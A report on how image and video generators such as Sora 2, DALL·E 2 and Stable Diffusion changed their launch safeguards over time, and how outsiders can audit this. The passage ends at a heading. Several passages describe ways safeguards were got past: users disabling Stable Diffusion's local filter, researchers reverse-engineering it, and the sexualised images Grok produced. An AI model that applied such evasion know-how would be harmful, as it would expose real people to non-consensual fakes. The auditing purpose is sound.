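# What happened to launch-time safeguards on image and video generators after release

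## What do companies promise when they release an image or video generator?

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a short video. Many can also animate, extend or alter a photo or clip that the user supplies. Sora, a video generator from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, started with something like television static and removed the noise over many steps until a video remained, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). The first public version made clips of up to 20 seconds. Sora 2, which OpenAI released on 30 September 2025, added speech and sound that matched the picture and could place a real person in an invented scene with that person's face and voice.

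Companies usually announce restrictions on an image or video generator the day they release it. These launch safeguards include invitation lists and logos on finished videos. Companies often describe them in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and covers its risks, tests and protections.

The safeguards are meant partly to prevent sexual images of real people made without their consent. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (AFP, 2026) cites a higher estimate, which includes images of children.

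Impersonation is a related problem, even when the result is not sexual. After the release of Sora 2, the actor Bryan Cranston alerted the performers' union SAG-AFTRA to possible abuses, NPR (2025) reported, and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about "disrespectful depictions" of him. The same techniques can make political candidates appear to say things they never said. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 known AI-made commercials in the 2026 US midterms, with no federal regulation of the practice. An AI-made advert does not have to deceive anyone, but Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts also worry about a cumulative effect, in which voters start to doubt genuine footage.

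Generators can also copy protected work, such as film characters. Sora 2's videos could include copyrighted material unless the owners opted out, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025), and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits "in particular cases".

### From the sign-up page to the complaint form

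A company can limit harm by restricting who may use the tool. OpenAI offered the original Sora only to adults. It released Sora 2 by invitation, starting in the United States and Canada. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the invitations as part of a cautious, step-by-step release, while the announcement published the same day, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), says they are meant to make sure that people "come in with your friends". Everyone who got in would also receive codes to hand out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Such invitations both restrict a product and advertise it, so a company may drop them for reasons that have little to do with safety.

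Once a user has access, filters check their requests. A filter, or classifier, is software that sorts material into what the rules allow and what they forbid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two checks for still pictures. First, a language model refuses requests that break the rules. Then a separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, examines the text of the remaining requests together with any uploaded image. The combination matters because a family photo and an instruction may each be harmless but together amount to a request for a fake. The original Sora also used lists of forbidden words, and a language model rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures (politicians, celebrities and other widely known people) before generating the video. A user could therefore get a video without the person they had asked for, rather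 than a refusal.

Companies add safeguards for uploaded faces because a single photo is enough to start a fake. In 2024 OpenAI let only some users upload pictures of people. For Sora 2 it built the cameo, a feature that lets users record their own likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) and choose who may use it. Users make a short video and sound recording in the app, following instructions meant to show that they are who they claim to be. Google similarly requires users who want a digital double in its Gemini Omni video model to record themselves reading out a series of numbers, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. In March 2026 OpenAI adopted a much lighter check for photos of other people, the attestation, in which users only state that they have the required consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora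 safely* (2026).

Input filters miss things, so companies also check the finished output. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran video frames, speech transcripts and written descriptions of the scene through safety models before showing the result. The original Sora's child-safety filters checked two frames per second of video, and its filter for election deception checked one. OpenAI tuned such filters with red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a system break its own rules. For the first Sora, outside testers in nine countries tried more than 15,000 generations. The Sora 2 card also lists blocking rates, all above 95 percent on OpenAI's own test prompts. Such figures may no longer apply after the filters change. OpenAI notes in the Images 2.5 card that its results apply to the model and safeguard configurations it tested.

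Filters can't detect some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's example in the 2024 card is a protest scene, which may be legitimate fiction until somebody posts it as news. Companies address this problem by marking what their generators produce. A visible watermark is a logo or other mark that viewers can see. A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal in the pixels or sound that only software can read. C2PA metadata is a signed record of a file's origin that is attached to the file; apps may show it to users as Content Credentials. A visible mark can warn someone scrolling through a feed, while the other two help only if software checks for them. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora, which were useful to its investigators but not to the public.

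A company can exempt some users from watermarking at launch. OpenAI put a visible watermark on the original Sora's videos "by default" but let paying customers download copies without it, because artists had told the company that the watermark got in the way of their work.

Reporting tools are the last resort when other safeguards fail. Users of the Sora app could report any video, profile or comment, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), and people who had recorded a cameo could see and delete every video that used it, including other users' drafts. OpenAI combined automated checks with human review and could penalise offenders, who got a chance to respond. Neither that post nor the system card sets a deadline for acting on a report. The app was also invitation-only, so its reporting tool did little for victims without an invitation. They may have to complain to the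 site where the video ends up. YouTube, for example, accepts removal requests from people who find their likeness in a video without permission, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reported.

### What OpenAI promised for Sora 2

Sora 2 is a convenient example because OpenAI documented its launch in detail. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so the product's full history is now on record. The table lists the main promises in the system card, in OpenAI's words, and the limits in that wording.

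| Safeguard | Wording in the card | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | "initial access to Sora 2 via limited invitations" | Initial access only |
| Photos of people | "restricting the use of image uploads that feature a photorealistic person" | Part of the initial rollout; "restricting" is weaker than "banning" |
| Video uploads | "not supporting video-to-video generation at launch" | Launch only |
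| Public figures | "not supporting text-to-video generation of public figures" | Initial launch; covers text prompts |
| Other real people | "blocking generations that include real people" | Initial launch; exempts users who consent through a cameo |
| Visible watermark | "Visible moving watermark on videos downloaded from sora.com or the Sora app" | Downloads from OpenAI's own site and app |
| C2PA metadata | "C2PA metadata on all assets" | OpenAI's own products |

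The card lists no safeguard for film characters or other copyrighted material. In a separate safety post, OpenAI promised to block music that imitates living artists or existing works, and to honour takedown requests from creators. Axios described the company's approach to other copyrighted material as hands-off, with rights holders left to ask for removal.

OpenAI ends its list of risks and protections by saying that "specific mitigations may change in the future". It does not say what evidence would justify a change, or that it would tell anyone about one. In the launch announcement, OpenAI pledges to "openly communicate any changes in our approach", but this comes in a passage about how the app might make money. Neither the card nor the safety post contains a similar pledge about safeguards.

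The Sora 2 card limits its marking promises to "First-party (1P) products", meaning the Sora app and website. The same card says Sora 2 would later be available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the model, so OpenAI knew at launch that videos would reach the public by a route its watermark promise did not cover. The card does extend scanning for child sexual abuse material to API and business customers, unless they meet strict criteria for an exemption. Google's wording for Gemini Omni has a similar limit. Its launch post, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, promises SynthID on "all videos", whereas Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* mentions SynthID and C2PA for content from the Gemini app, Google Flow or YouTube. By September 2026, OpenAI had gone further for still images, adding SynthID to those generated through its API as well.

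### Promises, settings and rules for users

Whether a company has broken its word depends on what kind of statement it made. A promise to keep a rule commits the company to future conduct. The closest thing to such a promise in the Sora 2 launch texts is about cameos: "Only you decide who can use your characters", with a right to revoke access at any time. The announcement originally used the word "cameos", as quoted in eWeek's *Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video*, but OpenAI later renamed the feature and edited its launch posts without changing their date. The sentence isn't limited to the launch period, so a user who recorded their face because of it could fairly expect that control to last.

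Most of the table consists of weaker statements that only describe the settings on launch day. "At launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark," OpenAI wrote in the safety post. That sentence could be accurate about the launch on 30 September 2025 even if OpenAI removed the watermark a week later. By March 2026, the corresponding line began "Many outputs".

Companies have reasonable grounds for not promising to keep their launch safeguards. They learn how people use a generator only after release, and filters that are too strict block harmless work. OpenAI measured that error as well as failures to block unsafe videos. A company that had to keep every initial restriction permanently might also impose fewer of them. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI didn't promise to announce changes, which would have limited its flexibility very little.

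OpenAI makes a stronger claim about public figures in Sora 2's system card than in its safety post. In the system card, it describes the model as "not supporting" them in videos generated from text, while in the safety post it says it will "take measures to block" them. If a convincing video of a president got through, the first statement would be wrong, but the second could still be true because it only commits OpenAI to trying.

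Usage policies commit a company to less than any other kind of promise, because they bind only users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid non-consensual intimate content, impersonation, political campaigning and election interference. They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which seems to leave room for fakes nobody would take for real. A user who makes a forbidden fake breaks these rules and may lose access, but OpenAI does not break them, even if its generator produced the fake without refusing. A ban in a usage policy is therefore poor evidence that the tool will refuse. The policies have one advantage over the launch documents, a public changelog with 14 dated entries going back to February 2021.

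These distinctions matter because a product's first day shapes how people outside the company judge it. The Axios report on the Sora launch described the invitation system, the ban on photos of people, the cameo check, the watermark and the credentials. Lawmakers are given similar descriptions. When a US senator wrote to OpenAI about intimate images, the company replied in December 2024 partly by citing the original Sora's limit on uploads of real people, which were open only to "a small group of users". OpenAI acknowledged that this was the case "initially", but it was still using a temporary limit to reassure the senator about a lasting risk. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that system cards cover only a product's safety measures at launch, so they have the same weakness as evidence.

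Companies may also plan from the start to relax a limit. Google released Gemini Omni without general editing of speech in videos, saying it was "still working to test this" and wanted to find a responsible way to offer it. Grok became more dangerous after its release, when xAI added a tool for editing pictures of real people. AFP traced the flood of sexualised images to that tool's rollout, and several countries then banned Grok. A regulator who examined Grok only at its original release would not have seen the tool.

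## How can an outsider tell whether a launch promise was kept?

To check a launch promise, an outsider has to compare what the company said at launch with what its generator does months later. Good records of either are scarce, because companies edit their web pages and outsiders can no longer test a model once the company withdraws it. The first step is therefore to save a copy of the promise's exact wording on launch day.

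The copy should include the date, the product and every qualifier, such as "at launch". System cards work well for this because they usually carry a date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, for example, is dated 21 April 2026. The card describes the protections as having the same foundations as those of version 1.5, so a complete baseline also needs the older card.

The outsider next needs to collect dated later versions. Open Terms Archive, a public project, has checked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. An older collection from the project covered 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025. These archives can date a policy change to within a day, but the current one holds only the versions that apply in the European Union. Both collections cover only terms and policies, so an outsider has to save launch posts and system cards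 separately.

Release notes, the short lists of changes that companies publish with updates, may include a new setting that is never added to the launch page. Users and reporters often notice a change first. A user's dated post showing what the generator now does can be better evidence of when the change happened than the article that quotes it.

### Repeating the same prompts

Documents show only what a company says about its rules. To find out what the generator does, an outsider has to run the same set of test prompts at intervals. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports a test of 161 prompts, most of them asking for a realistic picture of a person, on five image generators. The generators blocked 24.17 percent of the 805 attempts. Some rejected the prompt, some made an image and then withheld it as unsafe, and some showed a black screen.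 The researchers published the full list of prompts, which lets anyone repeat the audit but would also let a company block exactly those prompts, so a tester should keep some prompts private.

That audit covered a single point in time, as most do, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). Their system, AI Watchman, repeats its tests every two weeks. It gives text models encyclopedia passages on 421 social issues, asks them to repeat the passages and records refusals. In August 2025 it detected a sharp rise in how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused Israel-related content, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues suggest that news events at the time may explain the changes, but their data can only show when the behaviour changed.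 The same design would work for image generators, though judging pictures takes more labour than counting refusals.

Each round should include several attempts at every prompt, because the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for making interactive stories, reports that models refused several harmless requests, such as one asking OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some of the refusals, but not all, disappeared on a repeat attempt.

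Chance matters just as much when the generator should refuse the request. Suppose a filter stops a forbidden prompt nine times out of ten. A tester who tries the prompt once will probably report that the safeguard works. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting past the filter at least once, and so will probably report that it fails. Their results are comparable only if both say how many attempts they made.

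An outsider who counts refusals also has to check the images, since a generator can accept a request and leave out the forbidden part. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) therefore measures both how often models refuse and how often recognisable protected material appears in their images. The three strictest models refused about 80 percent of direct requests, two to five times their rate for indirect ones, so a change in wording between rounds of testing could look like a change in the safeguard. The paper also warns that only an experiment with the guardrails switched on and off could show that they reduce the protected material in the output. Outsiders can't normally run that experiment, so when a forbidden image stops appearing, they usually can't tell whether the company improved its filter or installed a new model that draws the subject badly.

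Some bans are beyond outside testing altogether. Nobody outside can lawfully try to produce sexual images of children to see whether a filter holds.

### Six outcomes

With texts, reports and tests in hand, an outsider can assign a safeguard to one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The safeguard still works as the launch text described | A later dated text, and tests that agree with it |
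| Tightened | The company extends the rule or adds a stricter one | A dated statement or a clear change in test results |
| Weakened with an announcement | The company narrows or drops the rule and says so by the time the change takes effect | The statement and its date |
| Weakened without an announcement | Users, reporters or testers notice the looser rule before, or without, any company statement | Dated examples of the new behaviour, and a search for a statement |
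| Kept on paper but failing in tests | The company still states the rule, but outsiders repeatedly get what it forbids | Repeated tests with the number of attempts |
| Ended with the product | The company closes the product while the rule is still in force | The closing date, and late evidence of the rule |

Many launch texts describe only the settings on the first day, so a company can later weaken a safeguard without breaking a promise. An email to all affected users counts as an announcement, although everyone else may learn of it only if somebody passes it to a reporter.

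The fifth outcome calls for the most caution. One forbidden image shows that a filter is imperfect, which most companies admit. Repeatedly getting such images is stronger evidence that the safeguard is weak, but without a test from launch day, an outsider can't tell whether it got worse or was equally weak at the start.

A safeguard can also move from one outcome to another, so the date of each change matters.

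### Counting the days

A launch safeguard's duration is the number of days from launch, counted as day 0, until the company first weakens it. If a saved copy of the page from day 40 contains the rule and the next saved copy, from day 70, does not, the duration can only be given as between 40 and 70 days. For a rule the company adds later, day 0 is the day it was added.

If a product closes while a safeguard is still in force, we can know only the minimum time the company would have kept it. Sora 2 closed 208 days after launch, so a launch safeguard still in force at the end lasted at least 208 days, and nobody can know whether OpenAI would have dropped it later. Safeguards still in force in running products also have only a minimum duration, which increases for as long as they remain in force.

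These minimums affect any average. In an invented example, a company weakens one rule on day 50 and another on day 100, and a third is intact when its product closes on day 208. Leaving out the third gives an average of 75 days, which makes safeguards look more fragile than they were. Including it gives an average of at least 119 days. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who leave a trial early, and count them up to the last day for which they have information.

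### An example: DALL·E 2's rules on faces

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the company called it a research project and gave it only to a screened group of testers. OpenAI changed its rules on realistic faces at least twice in the next six months, and reporters misreported some of the changes.

On 18 May 2022, OpenAI's Joanne Jang wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had asked early users "not to share photorealistic generations that include faces" and planned to continue the practice. The update does not give a starting date, but its wording suggests that the rule had applied since the preview began or soon after. This early rule depended on users' cooperation.

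Testers could upload photos of people at this stage. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, published in early June, described a content policy that allowed such uploads with the person's permission. The policy also asked users to avoid images of politicians but did not prohibit pictures of public figures in general.

On 21 June, day 76, OpenAI emailed its testers that it was relaxing one safeguard and tightening two others. Testers could now share realistic faces of people who did not exist. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quoted the email, in which OpenAI justified this change by citing two new restrictions. The system would refuse to depict any public figure (previously it had blocked only political ones), and it would no longer let users upload a face to generate similar ones.

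OpenAI restated both restrictions in public posts in July. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), dated 20 July, says the company rejects "image uploads containing realistic faces". Someone who had only that post would date the upload block four weeks too late.

OpenAI then lifted the block in September, no later than the 19th (day 166). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) covered the change on 20 September, but PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reproduced a post from 19 September in which a user showed variations of an uploaded photo.

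DALL-E 2 had no ban on face uploads at launch. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* noted that OpenAI had offered the feature earlier and then removed it. OpenAI's email also implied this by telling users "you miss using DALL-E" to try out hairstyles and edit family photos. The upload ban lasted about 90 days, from 21 June to 19 September, not the 166 days since launch. The limit on sharing, which probably dated from launch, lasted 76 days.

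OpenAI's written policy required users to have the consent of anyone in an uploaded photo in early June, and it still did in September. PetaPixel found it unclear how OpenAI would enforce the rule, and Creative Bloq doubted that enforcement was practical. Without tests, an outsider can't tell whether the rule worked.

#### Better filters or looser competitors?

OpenAI attributed the September change to improvements in its safety system. It told users that it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, reduced false alarms and built "new detection and response techniques". It also cited demand from filmmakers and from a reconstructive surgeon who used the tool to show patients likely results.

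Creative Bloq thought OpenAI was probably also influenced by user demand for the feature and by competition from rivals with fewer restrictions, such as Stable Diffusion. Silicon Republic described an increasingly crowded market, in which Google and Meta had both presented image generators since May. Creative Bloq added that many users had already found ways around the upload block. If so, OpenAI was giving up less protection than the rule implied.

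The two explanations could both be true, since better filters may have made the change possible while competition determined its timing. The most useful evidence would be error rates for the old and new filters on the same test images, with the dates of the tests. A large improvement shortly before September would support OpenAI's account, and little or no improvement would count heavily against it. Internal records could show whether OpenAI had set a condition in June for lifting the block, or whether its managers discussed Stable Diffusion. With more cases, an outsider could also check whether companies tend to relax rules after improving their filters or after a rival's release.

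OpenAI's email contained no error rates. In May, the company had reported that its systems flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations. These figures can't settle the question because they predate the upload block, come from a small group of screened users and omit any misuse that the systems missed. User demand is the only cause that appears in both accounts. The rest of OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

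### Where the evidence misleads

Published dates can be wrong, even in a company's own history. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the research preview in March and the beta in June, but the posts OpenAI published at the time put them in April and July. News reports contain similar errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) wrongly put the launch in mid-April. PetaPixel wrote in September that users had been unable to produce realistic faces until then, but OpenAI had let them share such images three months earlier.

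Edits to launch pages are harder to catch. After renaming cameos "characters", OpenAI edited several launch pages, including its safety post for Sora 2. That post still shows its launch date, even though it now carries a notice that the product has closed. Launch-day reports by Axios and the software developer Willison (2025) use the original name.

Between the launch and the later edit to the launch page, OpenAI had used "character" in a different sense. At the end of October 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* quoted OpenAI release notes saying that "character cameos" were for objects and animals and "not for real people". A reader who mistook the edited page for the original and then read those notes might think that the launch promise of control over "characters" covered only objects and animals.

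OpenAI had an innocent reason to change the name, because Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos, had sued it over the trademark. In December 2025 a federal judge extended a temporary order against the name (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit*, 2025), and she later barred it for as long as the lawsuit continues (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). The new name took no protection away from users, but a company could delete a promise just as quietly, and a reader who saw only the current page would not know. The best way to catch such a deletion is to compare the page with a copy from launch day or, failing that, with same-day articles that quote the text.

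Two testers can also encounter different rules on the same day. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Pro subscribers a separate, higher-quality model and set stricter permissions on likenesses for teenagers. A month later, people in some countries could join without an invitation code, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. A tester needs to record the country, the account type, the user's stated age and whether the request went through the company's app or its API, so that a difference between accounts isn't mistaken for a change over time.

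The testers may have an interest in the result. A firm that sells software for detecting fakes gains customers when a test shows that generators' safeguards fail. Its results may still be correct, but they deserve more weight if it publishes its prompts and all its attempts, including those the generator blocked. The generators' makers have the opposite interest. OpenAI's blocking rates for Sora 2, for example, came from its own test prompts.

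News coverage is biased towards failures, because a flood of fake nudes is more newsworthy than a watermark that is still in place after 200 days. Campaigners' records can have the same bias. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, so it leaves out rules that nobody changed or broke. An outsider can reduce the bias by listing every safeguard in the launch documents before searching for news, then checking each one. If they find no evidence about a safeguard, the right entry is "unknown", since the company may have kept its promise or nobody may have looked.

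## How long do limits on who can use a generator last?

Access limits are the launch safeguards whose dates are easiest to establish, because anyone can see whether a sign-up page is open. OpenAI's access limits have been short. It kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 for 175 days in 2022, and it dropped the invitation codes for Sora 2 in the United States and Canada after 29 days in 2025.

OpenAI announced both changes, but the purpose of the limits remains unclear. If a company restricts access for safety, it should widen access when it has evidence that doing so is safe. If it is short of computing power, it will widen access when it has more, regardless of the level of misuse. If it uses invitations to attract attention, it has little reason to keep them once the product is famous.

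### DALL·E 2's waiting list

OpenAI first gave DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May 2022, 42 days after launch, it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, a rate at which admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years. Jang wrote that the company hoped to go faster "as we learn more and gain confidence in our safety system".

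Nine weeks later, on 20 July, OpenAI started inviting a million people "over the coming weeks". Under the May limit, it could have admitted only about 9,000 people from the list in those nine weeks. OpenAI credited more accurate filters and continued monitoring by software and people, but gave no new misuse figures to compare with May's. It also introduced prices and capped the computing power each new user could use for free. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15.

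OpenAI removed the DALL-E 2 waitlist on 28 September 2022, day 175, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported. By then, 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day. The early testers took about six weeks to make their first 3 million. OpenAI said that learning from real use had improved its safety systems, "making wider availability possible today".

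The list probably helped with safety at first. In May, OpenAI was deactivating the accounts of users whose images broke its rules, and a banned user can't easily come back when new accounts are scarce. Having few users also gave the company time to adjust its filters before millions of people tried them.

Safety explains the later stages of the waitlist less well. OpenAI never named an error rate or any other condition for ending it. The company removed the waitlist 37 days after a rival, Stable Diffusion, became free for anyone to download. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another image generator, had looser filters than DALL·E 2 and could produce faces and pornography. OpenAI's posts don't mention rivals or a shortage of computing power, so an outsider can't tell how much either contributed.

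### Sora 2's invitation codes

In December 2024, OpenAI offered the first Sora only to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, and not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, according to its *Sora is here* (2024). The company said it was still trying to make the technology affordable for everyone.

Sora 2 was free, and OpenAI limited access by invitation rather than by price. Axios reported at the launch that OpenAI planned to give priority to Pro subscribers and heavy users of the first Sora, then to Plus and Team subscribers, then to everyone else. Each new user received four invitation codes for friends, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Sora 2 Vid Generator Has Sound and Social Features*. If people had used every code, 1,000 initial users could have become more than 1.3 million after five rounds.

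The main steps in opening the app were these:

| Date | Day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 0 | iPhone app opens by invitation in the US and Canada |
| 29 October 2025 | 29 | OpenAI waives codes in the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea |
| 30 October 2025 | 30 | OpenAI announces the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam |
| 4 November 2025 | 35 | Android app launches |
| December 2025 | – | App opens in Argentina, Mexico, Chile and other Latin American countries |
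| 26 April 2026 | 208 | App and website close |

OpenAI's post about the waiver of 29 October, which BGR reproduced, described it as "Limited time only" but gave no end date. Less than a week later, reporters disagreed about whether users needed a code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) said that Android users needed one. Android Authority's *Sora is finally live on Android, and you don't need an invite* (2025), published the same day, described downloading the app in the US and making videos straight away. The Android Authority report is better evidence for the US because its author tried the app.

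By December the codes seem to have stopped mattering. La Nación's *Sora, la aplicación de ChatGPT que permite generar videos, ya está disponible* reported the Latin American launch without mentioning an invitation, and El Cronista described the app as available to everyone in Argentina. Both reports contradict Gizmodo's *Can You Access Sora 2 Outside the US and Canada in 2026?* (2026), which says the app was never released outside North America and Asia. If Gizmodo is right that the app never reached Europe, Europe's exclusion lasted until the product closed, far longer than the codes did.

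### Safety, computing capacity or publicity?

OpenAI gave two official reasons for the invite codes, caution and bringing friends in together. In its launch announcement, it also warned that the free service was "subject to compute constraints". Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand* said the invitations helped OpenAI control growth, test its infrastructure and refine its moderation.

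The invite codes were a weak way to screen users. OpenAI chose the first users, but anyone with a code could then pass it to anyone else. People soon offered codes for sale, although OpenAI's terms forbade it. The invitations could still have slowed growth enough for moderators to keep up, and OpenAI said at launch that it was adding human moderators to deal with bullying.

The app drew attention quickly despite the codes. It had 100,000 downloads on its first day, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), and passed a million in less than five days. These figures overstate how many people could make videos, because anyone in the two launch countries could download the app and wait for access.

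OpenAI waived the codes in October, before it had solved a real shortage of computing capacity. Six days later, on 4 November, the company was calling the free service "completely unsustainable", The Decoder (2025) reported. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app was using significant computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. The timing of the waiver suggests that saving capacity was not the main purpose of the codes.

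The timing fits a push for growth better than a safety decision. OpenAI waived the codes the same week it expanded into Asia and launched a new feature, and it cited no safety result in its short post. The codes may still have had a safety purpose, since the company may have judged privately that its filters were ready. But nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the end of the limit from the company's safety documents.

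### Getting in through the API

An invitation requirement limits access only to the product it applies to. On 6 October 2025, when the Sora app still required a code, OpenAI released Sora 2 to outside developers through its API. Flora's *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) shows that the company, which makes a creative tool, was offering the model to its own customers a day later. The API therefore provided another way to use the model 23 days before OpenAI waived the app's codes.

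OpenAI still had rules for this group, and they were stricter than the app's in several respects, according to documentation quoted in *Sora 2 API*, a discussion on the company's developer forum.

| Subject | App and website at launch | API at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Invitation, US and Canada | Developers and their customers |
| Real people | Blocked, except users who consented through a cameo | Blocked |
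| Uploaded photos with faces | Restricted | Rejected |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Rejected |
| Visible watermark | On all videos | Not covered by the system card's promise |

The ban on all real people was probably the simplest option, because the API had no equivalent of the cameo check. Some of the API's rules were temporary too. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" rejected faces in uploaded images, and that developers would later be able to turn off a setting that kept all content suitable for under-18s.

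A maker that sells access to its model through an API can still enforce content rules, because the model stays on its servers and its filters still apply. Flora passed on OpenAI's list of restrictions to its customers almost word for word and could not switch them off. But the maker loses direct contact with the person making the video. It has to rely on the reseller to check ages, handle complaints and ban offenders, and the reseller's customers may never see the maker's warnings.

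The API also remained available after the app closed. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the API's closing date. Sora 2 was therefore available in some form for 359 days, 151 of them after the app closed. According to TechInformed (2026), OpenAI was still adding longer videos and higher resolution to the API in March 2026, less than two weeks before it announced the closure. Microsoft had built Sora into its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Gizmodo reports that it removed the feature only in late June. Whether a rule "ended with the product" therefore depends on whether "the product" means the app, the API or the Copilot feature.

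Resale has since become common. Gizmodo lists Google, Runway, Luma AI, Kuaishou and MiniMax as companies that sell developers access to their video models. Runway's API also offers some models from other makers, which puts another company between the maker and the user.

### Stable Diffusion and models anyone can download

Some makers give up control of access by publishing open weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own computer. The best-known early case is Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022.

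Stability AI also restricted access at first. In the second week of August it gave the code to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The official restriction lasted two weeks at most. On 22 August the company released the code and weights to everyone, in a form that ran on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

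In practice, Stability AI's limit ended even earlier. ActuIA reported that the model leaked onto the internet before the public release and that users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it. The limit depended on every recipient keeping the model files private. OpenAI had a similar number of testers in the spring, but they used DALL·E 2 on the company's servers and had no files to leak.

The public release included a safety filter, switched on by default. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), the filter compared each finished picture with 17 sensitive concepts and blocked it if the match was too close. A close match with any of three further concepts, which called for special care, made the filter stricter about the other 17. The developers had stored all the concepts only as strings of numbers, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer the filter to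 find out what it covered. They found that it checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore, and they could easily produce disturbing images that it missed.

Better engineering could fix those faults, but not the more basic problem that users could disable the filter. The filter ran as a separate step on the user's computer after the model had made the picture, and the user controlled the software. When OpenAI's filter blocks a request, the user has no other way to get an image from that model. Stability AI couldn't see what people asked for, suspend their accounts or make them install an update. If it published a safer version later, people could keep using the old files.

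A protection built into the model itself is harder to remove. OpenAI removed the most explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data, which would limit what the model could draw even with every filter switched off. But users can train a model with open weights further on their own images. Stability AI (2023) promoted this freedom to the US Congress, saying that open releases let developers "freely use, integrate, or adapt the underlying model". A developer who builds a hosted app on such a model can keep a filter running on its own servers, but the filter protects only that app.

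In 2026 Stability AI was still publishing the code and parameters of its models. Its *Stable Safety* says that a licence prohibits unlawful or exploitative use of the most capable ones. The licence gives the company grounds to act against a business that openly breaks it, but it can't stop an anonymous user from making an image at home. Any other maker of open image or video models faces the same limit, because it can enforce a licence only after someone has discovered the misuse and identified the user.

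Stability AI's main argument for openness is that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood". The study of its filter supports this, since outsiders could examine the code and publish its faults, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with DALL·E 2's filters. Openness also made the filter easier to switch off.

#### Does one open model undo everyone else's limits?

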